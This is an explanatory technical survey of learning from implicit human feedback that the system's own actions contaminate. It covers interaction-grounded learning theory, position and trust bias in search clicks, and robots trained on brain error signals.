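# Learning from implicit human feedback that the system's own actions influence

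## How a system's own actions enter the feedback it learns from

Implicit feedback is any signal a person gives while using a system without meaning to rate it. Examples include clicks, glances, copied paragraphs, time spent on a page, and the brief change in a person's brain activity after they notice a mistake. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, requires the person to stop and judge. Search engines and recommender systems have learned from clicks for more than two decades, and researchers now want to use similar signals to train chat assistants, robots, and devices that read brain activity.

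Companies want implicit feedback mainly because explicit ratings are scarce. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 1–3% of chatbot users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and asking for ratings too often can make people less satisfied. Users read, scroll and copy anyway, and a company can log these actions without interrupting them.

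Implicit feedback signals depend on what the system just did as well as on whether the person liked it. For example, people look longer at a long answer simply because it contains more text. An algorithm that learns from gaze can therefore treat longer gaze as approval and produce longer answers, which people look at for even longer. Feedback contamination here means that the feedback contains information about the action that does not come from the person's satisfaction.

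### The learning problem

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) formalized the problem in a way that later work has largely kept. In each round, the system observes a context *x*, such as a user's question, and takes one of *K* actions, *a*, such as showing a particular answer. The latent reward *r* is 1 if the action is what the person wanted and 0 otherwise. The system never observes *r*, only the feedback *y*, which can be a single number or something as large as a brain recording.

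A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action based on the context, and the value of a policy is the average reward it earns. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value. Regret is the reward lost over time compared with the best available policy.

In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answer for every context, so the algorithm can work out what each possible action would have earned. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees only the reward of the action it took. In interaction-grounded learning (IGL), it sees no rewards, so it must learn a policy and a reward decoder together from contexts, actions and feedback. The decoder is a function that estimates the reward *r* from the feedback *y*, and the algorithm uses these estimates in place of real rewards. An accurate decoder reduces the task to an ordinary contextual bandit. But if the decoder tracks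 the action instead of the reward, the policy will optimise the wrong thing, and there may be no sign of this in the logs.

In a causal graph of this problem, the context influences the action, because the policy uses the context to choose the action. Both influence the reward, since satisfaction depends on what the person wanted and what they got. The reward then influences the feedback. The learner relies on this chain from action to reward to feedback, but the graph may also have arrows directly from the action and the context to the feedback. The learner observes the action and the feedback but not the reward, so it cannot determine by inspection how much of the influence on the feedback passed through the reward.

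Copying text from a chat assistant illustrates both of the extra arrows. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a copy as the product of two yes-or-no quantities, so it occurs only when the user likes the answer and is also inclined to react at all. Users often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a line of open conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A raw count of copies therefore favours factual answers over conversation for reasons that have little to do with quality. A missing copy is also hard to interpret, because a satisfied user who had no use for the text leaves the same record as a dissatisfied one.

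### Three routes of influence

A system's action enters the feedback most directly when the person sees or hears it, because the signal then reflects the action itself as well as any judgment of it. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, describe a person who imagines a number while a computer reads their brain activity, guesses the number and displays the guess. The next recording reflects both seeing the digit and recognizing whether it is right, and both responses can come from the same region of the brain. They also mention an eye tracker that lets a patient with motor neurone disease type by looking at letters. When the software adjusts its calibration, the patient's gaze responds to the new offset as well as to whether the intended letter was typed.

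Reading behaviour also depends on what the system shows. Chang and colleagues recorded the gaze and mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read chatbot answers. People reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over the text, but spent more of their time on the early part of long ones. When two answers appeared side by side, people read the left one faster. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of chatbot answers, found average correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between word length and several measures of reading. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that time spent on web pages depends on topic, readability and length as well as on satisfaction.

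A system can also influence feedback through people's expectations and habits, which shift as the system improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly while avoiding certain cells. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two of three episodes, it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the last, it always took a safe but roundabout path. The first step of that episode was identical for everyone, but its mean rating was 9.8 among people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 among those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well. The experiment shows that people can rate the same action in the same place positively or negatively depending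 on what came before. It bears on implicit signals only by analogy, because the participants knew that they were giving feedback.

Some evidence suggests a similar effect in signals that people do not control. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) recorded scalp electrical activity while people watched algorithms indicate which way an arrow pointed. Some algorithms were right 90% of the time and others 60%. Two brain responses follow an observed error. The later one was larger when the error came from a reliable algorithm, whose errors were rarer, while the earlier one did not differ significantly. With 19 people in the analysis, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that a system that learns from people's reactions to its errors may change those reactions as it makes fewer errors.

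Most laboratory work with robots leaves little room for people's expectations to change with the robot's skill. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used error-related potentials, the brief changes in scalp electrical activity that occur when a person notices an error. In most of them, the experimenters programmed the robot to err at random on 20–35% of trials. One of the studies found that the response shrank as some participants grew bored in the second half of the task, a change unrelated to how bad the error was.

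The last way a system's actions enter its feedback is by changing what people want and do. A recommender that keeps showing one kind of video may give its users a taste for it, and a chat assistant may change what its users ask for. In the causal graph, an action in one round then influences the contexts and rewards of later rounds. Better decoding does not help much here, because even if a decoder measured satisfaction perfectly, the system would still be rewarded for satisfaction it had produced by changing the person.

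Formal work on IGL deals almost entirely with perception. In 2021, Xie and colleagues assumed a stationary environment, where contexts come independently from one fixed distribution and the way people produce feedback stays the same. This rules out shifting expectations and changing wants. Maghakian and colleagues, however, observe that the ways people signal preference change as recommender systems and their users evolve, and they use this to argue against hand-tuned reward formulas.

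### How this differs from ordinary confounding

In statistics, a confounder is usually a common cause of a treatment and an outcome. Video length is a standard example in video recommendation. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) treats length as a cause of both the system's decision to show a video and the time people spend watching it. A model that ignores length will attribute some watch time to a video's appeal when that time comes from the video's length. The recommender then shows more long videos and collects more data of the same kind, which amplifies the bias.

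Well-understood methods can correct for a common cause such as video length. One can compare videos of the same length, or choose at random which videos to show, so that length no longer influences exposure.

Randomizing a system's actions does not solve the problem of contaminated feedback. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each reader of a chatbot gets a short or a long answer. Action and reward then have no common cause, and the experiment gives an excellent estimate of how much answer length changes gaze time. The designer, however, wanted to know how much it changes satisfaction. Randomization removes other influences on the action, but the action still influences the feedback directly, so answer length can change gaze time without changing satisfaction. The IGL (interaction-grounded learning) algorithms of 2021 and 2022 start from data gathered with random actions and still need further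 assumptions.

Below, "confounding between action and reward" means that the system's action affects both the reward and the rest of the feedback. A statistician might reasonably call this a measurement problem, since the feedback that is supposed to measure satisfaction also reacts to the action itself.

### A worked example: answer length

Take a chat assistant that can answer briefly or at length and that learns from gaze. A short answer holds the reader's gaze for 5 seconds and a long one for 15. Satisfaction adds 3 seconds in either case. Short answers satisfy 80% of readers and long ones 40%. (The numbers are invented, and real gaze is far noisier.)

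Mean gaze time is 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 seconds for short answers and 15 + 0.4 × 3 = 16.2 seconds for long ones. A naive learner that treats gaze as reward will therefore show everyone long answers. This satisfies 40% of readers when short answers would have satisfied 80%, a regret of 0.4 per reader. More data only increase the learner's confidence in this choice. It would choose long answers whatever the satisfaction rates. Even if short answers satisfied every reader and long ones satisfied none, the mean gaze times would be 8 and 15 seconds, so the learner would still show long answers.

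An obvious fix, subtracting each format's mean, removes the 10 seconds that long answers gain from their length, but it also removes the 1.2 seconds that reflect the difference in satisfaction. After the subtraction, a satisfied reader of a short answer scores 8 − 7.4 = 0.6 and a dissatisfied one 5 − 7.4 = −2.4. For long answers, the scores are 1.8 and −1.2. Each format's scores now necessarily average zero across readers, so they give no basis for favoring either format overall when used as rewards. They still contain information about which readers like a given format more than other readers do.

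Real systems use methods similar to this subtraction. In functional brain imaging, researchers commonly regress out the experimental conditions and analyse the residuals (Xie and colleagues, 2021). If the condition is the system's own action, the regression also removes any average difference in reward between actions. Video platforms have used the completion rate, which is watch time divided by the video's length, and other methods that normalise watch time among videos of similar length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, point out that such methods usually treat every complete viewing as a sign of equally high interest. But in two public datasets, KuaiRand and WeChat, they found that viewers who finished a longer video were more likely to like or forward it than viewers who finished a short one.

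A better approach is to look at how gaze times vary within each format. For short answers, 20% of readers cluster at 5 seconds and 80% at 8. For long answers, 60% cluster at 15 seconds and 40% at 18. The learner can find these groups and their sizes without knowing anything about satisfaction. If the satisfied readers are the ones who look longer in each format, the true satisfaction rates are 80% for short answers and 40% for long ones. But people might also linger over answers that confuse them, and the gaze times fit all four ways of labeling the groups equally well.

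| Group taken as satisfied, short answers | Group taken as satisfied, long answers | Inferred satisfaction, short | Inferred satisfaction, long | Format chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 18 seconds | 80% | 40% | Short |
| 8 seconds | 15 seconds | 80% | 60% | Short |
| 5 seconds | 18 seconds | 20% | 40% | Long |
| 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 20% | 60% | Long |

Each format needs its own labelling, so *K* formats would have 2 to the power *K* possible labellings. In real data, the groups also may not correspond to satisfaction at all. Zhao and colleagues found two clear peaks in the watch times of 30-second videos, since most people either skip such a video or finish it. Their explanation is that the end of the video cuts viewing short, so the people who finish include some with mild interest and some who would gladly have watched more.

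### Sign ambiguity

The labelling problem affects any decoder that fits the data, because its exact opposite, which outputs 1 wherever the decoder outputs 0 and 0 wherever it outputs 1, fits equally well unless something outside the data rules it out. Xie and colleagues argued this in 2022 by taking an arbitrary environment and constructing a second one with success and failure swapped. Actions that satisfy the person in the first disappoint them in the second, and the feedback that accompanies satisfaction in the first accompanies disappointment in the second. Both environments generate identical contexts, actions and feedback, but the best policy in one is the worst in the other. Their 2021 paper had already proved a related result for clustering, that a method that groups feedback without accounting for how the groups depend on the chosen actions cannot reliably identify which group means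 success.

So the designer has to supply a fact about the reward, usually that a baseline policy has a low (or high) success rate. A policy that might be either very good or very bad cannot serve as the baseline. Random guessing among many options, for instance, is usually wrong, so if a decoder labels most random guesses as successes, the designer should flip its labels. In the answer-length example, suppose the designer knows that short answers satisfy more than half of their readers. The larger group, at 8 seconds, must then be the satisfied one, and both labellings that remain in the table favour short answers. To learn how good the long answers are, the designer would need a separate fact about them. For feedback that contains the action, Xie and colleagues in 2022 therefore required a baseline for each action, with its success rate known to be low or known to be high.

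### When no algorithm can succeed

Sign ambiguity leaves the learner with two groups to label, but in the worst case it has no groups to label at all. Xie and colleagues in 2022 consider feedback that only repeats the context and the action, so that *y* = (*x*, *a*), in a world where context and action fully determine the reward. A function therefore exists that computes *r* from *y* without error, but the learner cannot find it, because the feedback adds nothing to the context and action it already knew.

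An algorithm that finds the best policy in one such environment will fail in another that has the same contexts and actions, but whose rewards make a different policy best and the first policy a poor one. Feedback in the second environment is still just the context and the action, so the algorithm receives exactly the same data and behaves the same way. Such a second environment can be constructed for any algorithm and any amount of data, as long as there are at least two policies to choose between. In the example, if every short answer held a reader's gaze for exactly 5 seconds and every long one for exactly 15, whether or not the reader was satisfied, even data from a billion readers would not show which format people prefer.

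Learning the reward therefore requires an assumption about how the feedback relates to the context and the action once the reward is fixed, as well as the assumption that the feedback "contains" the reward.

### The assumptions that make learning possible

Most of these assumptions are conditional independence assumptions, meaning that two quantities carry no information about each other once a third is known. Each one removes arrows from the causal graph.

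- **Digits with picture feedback:** given the reward, feedback is independent of context and action. Xie and colleagues assumed this in 2021, and Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, enforce it during training.
- **Imagined numbers and brain signals:** given the action and the reward, feedback is independent of the context. Xie and colleagues adopted this in 2022 for action-inclusive feedback, which depends on the action as well as on the reward.
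- **News and image recommendation:** given the user and the reward, feedback is independent of the item shown. Maghakian and colleagues introduced this version, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, proved guarantees under it.
- **Booking dialogues:** given the context, the final state and the reward, feedback is independent of the earlier steps and of the last action, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, assume.
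- **Copies and clicks in chat:** given the prompt and the answer, a user's inclination to react is independent of whether the user likes the answer. The method of Wang and colleagues relies on this.

Designers cannot check such a condition directly from the logs, because the logs do not contain the reward it refers to. They have to use their knowledge of the setting to judge whether it holds. A smart speaker that listens for a user's habitual words of approval or annoyance might come close to meeting the 2021 condition, since those words may depend on little besides whether the response was useful.

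The answer-length example satisfies only the condition for action-inclusive feedback. The format and the reader's satisfaction together determine gaze time, whoever the reader is and whatever the question. The example violates the condition that Maghakian and colleagues use, because an equally satisfied reader looks at a short answer for 8 seconds and a long one for 18. Their method treats any feedback that helps to predict the action as evidence about the reward, because under their condition only the reward could connect the feedback to the action. But here gaze time predicts the format perfectly for both satisfied and dissatisfied readers.

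## Search engines: separating relevance from the position of a result

Web search is one of the oldest and most thoroughly studied cases of contaminated feedback. The context is the user's query, the action is the order in which the engine lists the results, and the feedback is mostly clicks. Each result's latent reward is its relevance, meaning whether it is what the user was looking for. People are more likely to look at results near the top, and therefore to click on them, which researchers call position bias. They may also judge a result more favourably because it is near the top, which researchers call trust bias. If an engine treats clicks as approval, the top result gets clicks because of its position, and those clicks then keep it at the top.

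### What people look at and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions. Half of the questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and half required finding a fact. The students chose their own queries. The researchers used the gaze data only to explain the clicks, not to train a system.

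The first phase had 34 participants, 29 of whom produced usable eye data. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. This could mean that Google usually puts the better result first, so in a second phase, with 22 participants, the researchers changed the order. A proxy server gave one group Google's original ranking, swapped the top two results for another, and reversed the whole list for a third. Sixteen students produced usable eye data (six, five and five in the three groups), and none suspected manipulation. Human judges separately ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked.

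The counts below cover results pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. "First" and "second" refer to the order the student saw.

| Order | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
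| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

If only relevance mattered, the better result would win equally often in either position. In the normal order, it won 19 of 20 times when first and 2 of 7 when second. In the swapped order, it won 15 of 16 times when first and 7 of 17 when second. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports a p-value of 0.003 for each of these differences. The test treats every results page as independent, but the two groups had only 11 students in total, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. Still, the first result drew more clicks in every row of the table.

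It is less clear that users' trust in the search engine is why position influences clicks. In 2005 the researchers concluded that users substantially trust the engine to judge relevance. In 2007 they concluded only that position influences clicks, and called trust a conjecture. The later wording seems right to us, because in the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 56.8% of the time. Some of them may just have taken the first result that seemed good enough.

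Relevance clearly mattered too. When Google's results were shown in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved down the page from 2.66 to 4.03. But the students also clicked on worse results, whose average rank by the judges, where 1 is best, went from 2.10 to 2.45, as Joachims and colleagues reported in 2007. A click therefore depends on the quality of the other results on the page as well as on the result itself.

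One response is to use clicks to compare results rather than to judge each result on its own. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped results or reversed their order.

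Preferences inferred from a click below a skipped result can only contradict the existing order, and algorithms trained on them tend to reverse the ranking. Comparing a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it mostly confirms the existing order. Joachims and colleagues calculated in 2005 that a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would produce preferences of this second kind that were 62.4% accurate, because Google's ranking was already good.

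### Weighting clicks by the chance that someone looked

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected each click for its position instead. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, starts from a simple model of clicking: a user clicks a result if and only if they examine it and find it relevant. Examination depends only on the position, *k*, and relevance does not depend on the position at all. Let *e*ₖ be the probability that a user examines position *k*, and *v* the probability that a user with this query finds this document relevant. Then

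P(click) = *e*ₖ × *v*

To estimate the relevance *v* from the logged click rate, the designer needs *e*ₖ. In a small share of searches, the engine randomly swaps the top result with the result at position *k*. The same document then appears at both positions for comparable groups of users, with click rates of *e*₁ × *v* at the top and *e*ₖ × *v* at position *k*. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels *v* and leaves *e*ₖ / *e*₁, the examination rate at position *k* relative to the top. The absolute examination rates remain unknown, but the ratios are enough to rank documents because the unknown factor *e*₁ is the same for all of them.

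The algorithm then counts each click as 1/*e*ₖ clicks, and anything without a click as zero. Since a click occurs with probability *e*ₖ × *v*, the expected value of this weighted count is

(*e*ₖ × *v*) × (1/*e*ₖ) = *v*

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many searches equals the true relevance, regardless of where the engine displayed the document. This requires *e*ₖ to be greater than zero, because a result that nobody sees gets no clicks to weight.

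As an invented example, suppose 90% of users examine the first result and 30% examine the second. Document A is relevant to 40% of the people who type a certain query and document B to 60%, but the engine lists A first. In 1,000 searches, A gets 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 360 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 180. Raw clicks therefore make A look twice as good as B, although B is relevant to more people.

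In another 1,000 searches with the order swapped, A gets 120 clicks and B gets 540. Each document gets a third as many clicks in second place as in first, so users examine the second position a third as often. Counting each second-place click in the original log three times gives A 360 clicks and B 540, which is the correct ratio of 40 to 60. Dividing by the absolute examination rates instead would give 360/0.9 = 400 for A and 180/0.3 = 600 for B.

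For this one query, the swap alone would have shown that B is better. The weights are useful because the designer can estimate them from a small experiment and apply them to every other query in the log, including queries that only one person typed. Earlier click models generally required many instances of the same query to estimate the relevance of its results.

Random swaps work here because of the assumption that moving a document leaves its relevance unchanged. A swap changes the action's direct effect on the feedback while holding the reward fixed, so the designer can measure that effect separately. Randomizing the length of a chatbot's answers failed in the earlier example because it changes both at once. The click model's assumption that people click relevant results and never irrelevant ones also removes the sign ambiguity.

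Weighting the clicks makes the estimates noisier. In the example, a single search gives B a weighted value of 3.33 with probability 0.18 and zero otherwise, so the variance is 1.64, compared with 0.24 if every user examined the result. A few stray clicks on results far down the page can carry very large weights. Practitioners often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias.

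### Wrong probabilities and misplaced trust

If the designer uses a wrong examination probability, the estimate converges to the true relevance multiplied by the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. Suppose the designer assumes that 60% of users examine the second position, but only 30% do. B's 180 clicks then become 300, A still has 400, and the engine keeps the wrong order however much data it collects. If the assumed probability is too low, the engine promotes results that belong lower down. Joachims and colleagues found in 2016 that their method was robust to a good deal of such error in simulations, and that it substantially improved results on a working search engine.

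Trust bias is a deeper problem because it produces clicks that relevance does not explain. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model in which users sometimes click an irrelevant result they have examined, and do so more often near the top. The probability of a click then has the form

P(click) = *a*ₖ × *v* + *b*ₖ

where *b*ₖ is the rate at which users click a completely irrelevant document at position *k*, and *a*ₖ is how much that rate rises if the document is certain to be relevant.

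In the same example, suppose users click every relevant result they examine, but also half of the irrelevant results they examine in first place and a tenth of those in second place. A's click rate in first place is then 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 63%, and B's in second place is 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 19.2%. Dividing by the correct examination probabilities gives 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B, so A wrongly appears more relevant than B.

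No other choice of weights solves this, because the right weight for a click depends on the document's relevance, which the designer is trying to find out. Two equally relevant documents should receive equal scores. If both are completely irrelevant, their click rates are 45% in first place and 3% in second, so a second-place click should count 15 times as much as a first-place click. If both are certain to be relevant, the rates are 90% and 30%, so it should count only three times as much. Vardasbi and colleagues use a similar two-document argument to prove that no weights work unless trust inflates clicks on relevant and irrelevant results in the same proportion, which they consider too unlikely to matter in practice.

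Vardasbi and colleagues subtract *b*ₖ from each observation before dividing by *a*ₖ. This gives (0.63 − 0.45) / 0.45 = 0.4 for A and (0.192 − 0.03) / 0.27 = 0.6 for B, which are the true values. A result that nobody clicks now receives a negative score, and the penalty is largest where misplaced clicks are most common. The correction needs two numbers for each position instead of one. They estimate these numbers and relevance together from the click log, so errors in either can spread to the other.

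The designer can at least use swaps to detect that the simpler model is wrong. Under that model, moving down one place cuts every document's clicks by the same proportion. With trust bias, A keeps 22% of its click rate when it moves from first to second place, and B keeps 27%.

A biased estimator can still be useful. Before this proof, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the weights for trust and got significantly better rankings in searches of email and other personal documents, although the proof shows that their method cannot fully remove the bias.

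### When the old ranking was already good

Random swaps show some users worse results, so companies often try to infer position bias from ordinary logs. A common tool is the two-tower model, in which one neural network scores a document's relevance from its features and another scores the effect of its position. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, the engine discards the position network and ranks by the relevance score. YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have used such models.

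Several researchers noticed that two-tower models ranked results worse when they were trained on clicks collected by a better ranking system. This is a problem for a company that keeps improving its search engine. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) examined two explanations.

One problem is that click data may not determine which document is more relevant. If the engine in the example (without trust bias) always lists A first and B second, the click rates in the log are 36% and 18%. These rates could result from examination rates of 90% and 30% with relevance of 40% and 60%, or from an examination rate of 90% in both positions with relevance of 40% and 20%. B is more relevant in the first case and A in the second, and no amount of data from this ranking can distinguish the two cases.

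Chen and colleagues had worked out in 2024 what it takes to rule this out. In their graph, each position is a dot, and a line connects two dots if the same document has appeared in both positions for the same query. If all the dots are connected, directly or through other dots, the click data determine relative relevance, even if some documents never move. Hager and colleagues showed in 2025 that similar documents in different positions can approximately substitute for the same document appearing in both, provided that the relevance network gives similar documents similar scores.

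This makes it possible to learn from a fixed ranking, but adding features to help a model predict clicks leaves fewer documents that closely resemble each other. If examination also depends on content type and device, the number of combinations to connect grows quickly. For example, five positions, three content types and two devices make 30 combinations.

The other explanation is confounding, where a good ranking makes position and relevance so closely correlated that the model cannot separate their effects. Hager and colleagues proved that this correlation does no harm if the data determine the answer and the model can represent how users click. It does harm when the model makes systematic errors that correlate with position. Suppose the old engine promoted documents using a business rule that is not recorded in the new model's data. The promoted documents draw extra clicks that the new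 model cannot attribute to their features, so it attributes them to the top positions.

They tested this with simulated clicks on a Bing dataset of about 31,500 queries. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the true position effects even from clicks on the strongest ranking. When they hid 36 of the 136 document features from the model, its estimates were inaccurate, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. An upside-down ranking that put the best documents last caused equally large errors. The error therefore depended on how strongly the old ranking tied particular documents to particular positions, not on the ranking's quality.

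Their results also suggest that earlier experiments had exaggerated the effect. Those experiments simulated a good search engine by sorting documents by experts' relevance labels, which no model could fully predict from the available features. When Hager and colleagues sorted by a trained model's predictions instead, most of the decline disappeared. Weighting each record by the inverse of how often the engine had shown that document in that position removed the amplification, but not the error that the wrong model caused by itself. The weighting did not help when the ranking never varied. These results come from simulations in which users behaved as the two-tower model assumes, so they identify a mechanism but do not show how large the problem is on real sites.

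*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much bias remains in relevance scores after correction. It uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. The conditioning is needed because a competent engine puts relevant results near the top, so even accurate relevance scores should correlate with position. Penalizing the leaked bias during training reduced the measured leakage and improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position bias and trust bias interacted strongly. Researchers are also still developing the basic position model, as in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026).

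### The test on Baidu's search data

Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, often generated by the same kind of model the corrections assume. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions, along with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. The dataset's creators found that four standard corrections did no better overall than using the clicks uncorrected.

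Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected flaws in that first comparison. A random ordering of the results scored higher than every method in it, and over 20% of the documents in the data were placeholders without useful content. They cleaned the data, trained better language models and tuned the methods again. Their main measure is higher when documents that experts rated relevant appear near the top of the first ten results. The table shows some scores for models that rank from text.

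| What the researchers trained | How it learned from clicks | Clicks at face value | Inverse weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ranking model on fixed text features | Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small ranking model on fixed text features | Whole results page together | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Full language model | Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Full language model | Whole results page together | 8.48 | 7.45 |

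A random order scored 6.69. Inverse weighting raised the score slightly in one row and lowered it in the others, by a large amount for the full language models. Other corrections brought small gains in some set-ups, and a two-tower objective raised the first full language model's score from 7.25 to 7.46. But learning from whole pages instead of single results generally made a larger difference than correcting for position. BM25, a decades-old formula that measures how well a document's words match the query, scored 9.54 without learning from clicks and beat every click-trained model in the study.

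Position bias was certainly present, since four ways of estimating it gave similar results. This agreement also makes it likely that the data were sufficient to determine the position effects. Among the methods that output click probabilities, every corrected version predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one. However, the better predictions did not lead to rankings that the experts preferred.

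In 2024, Hager and colleagues could not determine why. One possible reason is that the models trained on results that had already reached the top ten, whereas the experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position model allows. Or experts and users may want different things, since a searcher may be looking for something that a rater cannot guess from the query. In that case, the expert ratings are an imperfect stand-in for the latent reward, and a correction could bring the ranking closer to what users want while its score on this test stayed flat or fell.

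## Robots that learn from the brain's response to errors

For more than two decades, researchers have tried to use error-related potentials (ErrPs), the brain's responses to errors a person notices, to correct and train machines. In the terms used above, the action is the robot's movement, the feedback is the brain recording, and the latent reward is whether the person thought the movement was right. But the recording also contains the person's response to seeing the movement, including their eye movements, so a reward decoder can learn to recognize the robot's movement instead of the person's judgment of it.

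### Detecting an error from one recording

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews how people respond to errors by brain-controlled devices. After an error, the average voltage over the front and middle of the head is higher than after a correct movement at about 200 milliseconds, lower at about 250 and higher again at about 320. Much of this activity seems to come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the two halves of the brain that helps people monitor their actions.

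Averaging over many errors makes the pattern visible, but a robot has to detect the response after each movement, and unrelated brain activity largely hides it in a single recording. Researchers therefore train a classifier. They program a device to make errors at known moments, record people watching it, and label each recording "error" or "correct". They then filter out fast fluctuations and keep the part of the signal where the response should be. *Task-dependent signal variations in EEG error-related potentials for brain-computer interfaces*, by Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, describes a typical set-up. They took the voltages at eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after each movement, which gave 312 numbers per recording, and reduced these to about 25. They then used linear discriminant analysis, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers and reports an error if the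 sum falls on one side of a threshold.

Most of the studies that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed report accuracies of 70–80%. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because errors are usually rare in these experiments. If 20% of a device's movements are errors, a classifier that never detects an error is 80% accurate. Separate figures for errors and correct movements are more informative. In one of their tasks, Iturrate and colleagues correctly classified 78% of the errors and 89% of the correct movements.

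### From a decoded probability to a reward

Many classifiers output a probability of error, *p*, which a designer can turn into a reward such as 1 − *p*. The robot then learns to favour movements that earn more reward. The classifier does not have to be very accurate for this to work, but its mistakes must not depend on the action.

To see why, take a decoder that simply gives a reward of 1 when it detects no error and 0 when it does. Let *v* be the share of times that a movement is right, *d* the share of errors the decoder detects, and *f* the share of correct movements it wrongly flags. The average reward for the movement is then

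*v* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *d*) = (1 − *d*) + *v* × (*d* − *f*)

If *d* and *f* are the same for every movement, and *d* is larger than *f*, a movement that is right more often always has a higher average reward. Suppose *d* is 80% and *f* is 10%, and that movement A is right 60% of the time and movement B 50%. The average reward is 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B. The noise shrinks the difference from 0.10 to 0.07, so the robot needs more data, but it still learns to prefer A.

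Now suppose that A also makes people move their eyes, so the share of correct A movements flagged by the decoder rises to 30%. A's average reward falls to 0.50, and the robot learns to prefer B, however much data it collects. (These numbers are invented.) Evidence that robots can learn from a noisy decoder therefore doesn't show that they can learn from a contaminated one.

### From cursors to robot arms

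Much of the early work used a cursor that moved in steps towards a target. In a study by Ferrez and Millán, five people controlled the cursor by imagining movements, and a classifier recognized their brain responses to its errors with about 80% accuracy. In a later test with two people, the computer moved the cursor back whenever it detected an ErrP, which cut the share of wrong commands from about 30% to less than 9%.

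Chavarriaga and colleagues also describe how devices went from undoing errors to learning from them. Chavarriaga and Millán treated each detected error as a negative reward, and their analysis of recordings from six people suggested that a device could learn the best policy even with an imperfect decoder. Iturrate and colleagues then tested this live with two people, who each chose a target and watched a simulated robot move. The robot learned to reach the target in 92% of runs for one person and 75% for the other. By 2020, Akinola and colleagues were using brain signals to speed up robot learning on tasks that rarely gave a reward.

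In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) of Korea University applied the same idea to a harder task. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting the objects around it. Their brain data came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder on data from the other 11, and its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%.

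They compared three rewards. The sparse reward depended only on completing the task and avoiding collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed guidance towards an ideal path. The brain-based reward replaced this guidance with 1 − *p*, multiplied by a weight. Of the weights they tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the largest worked best.

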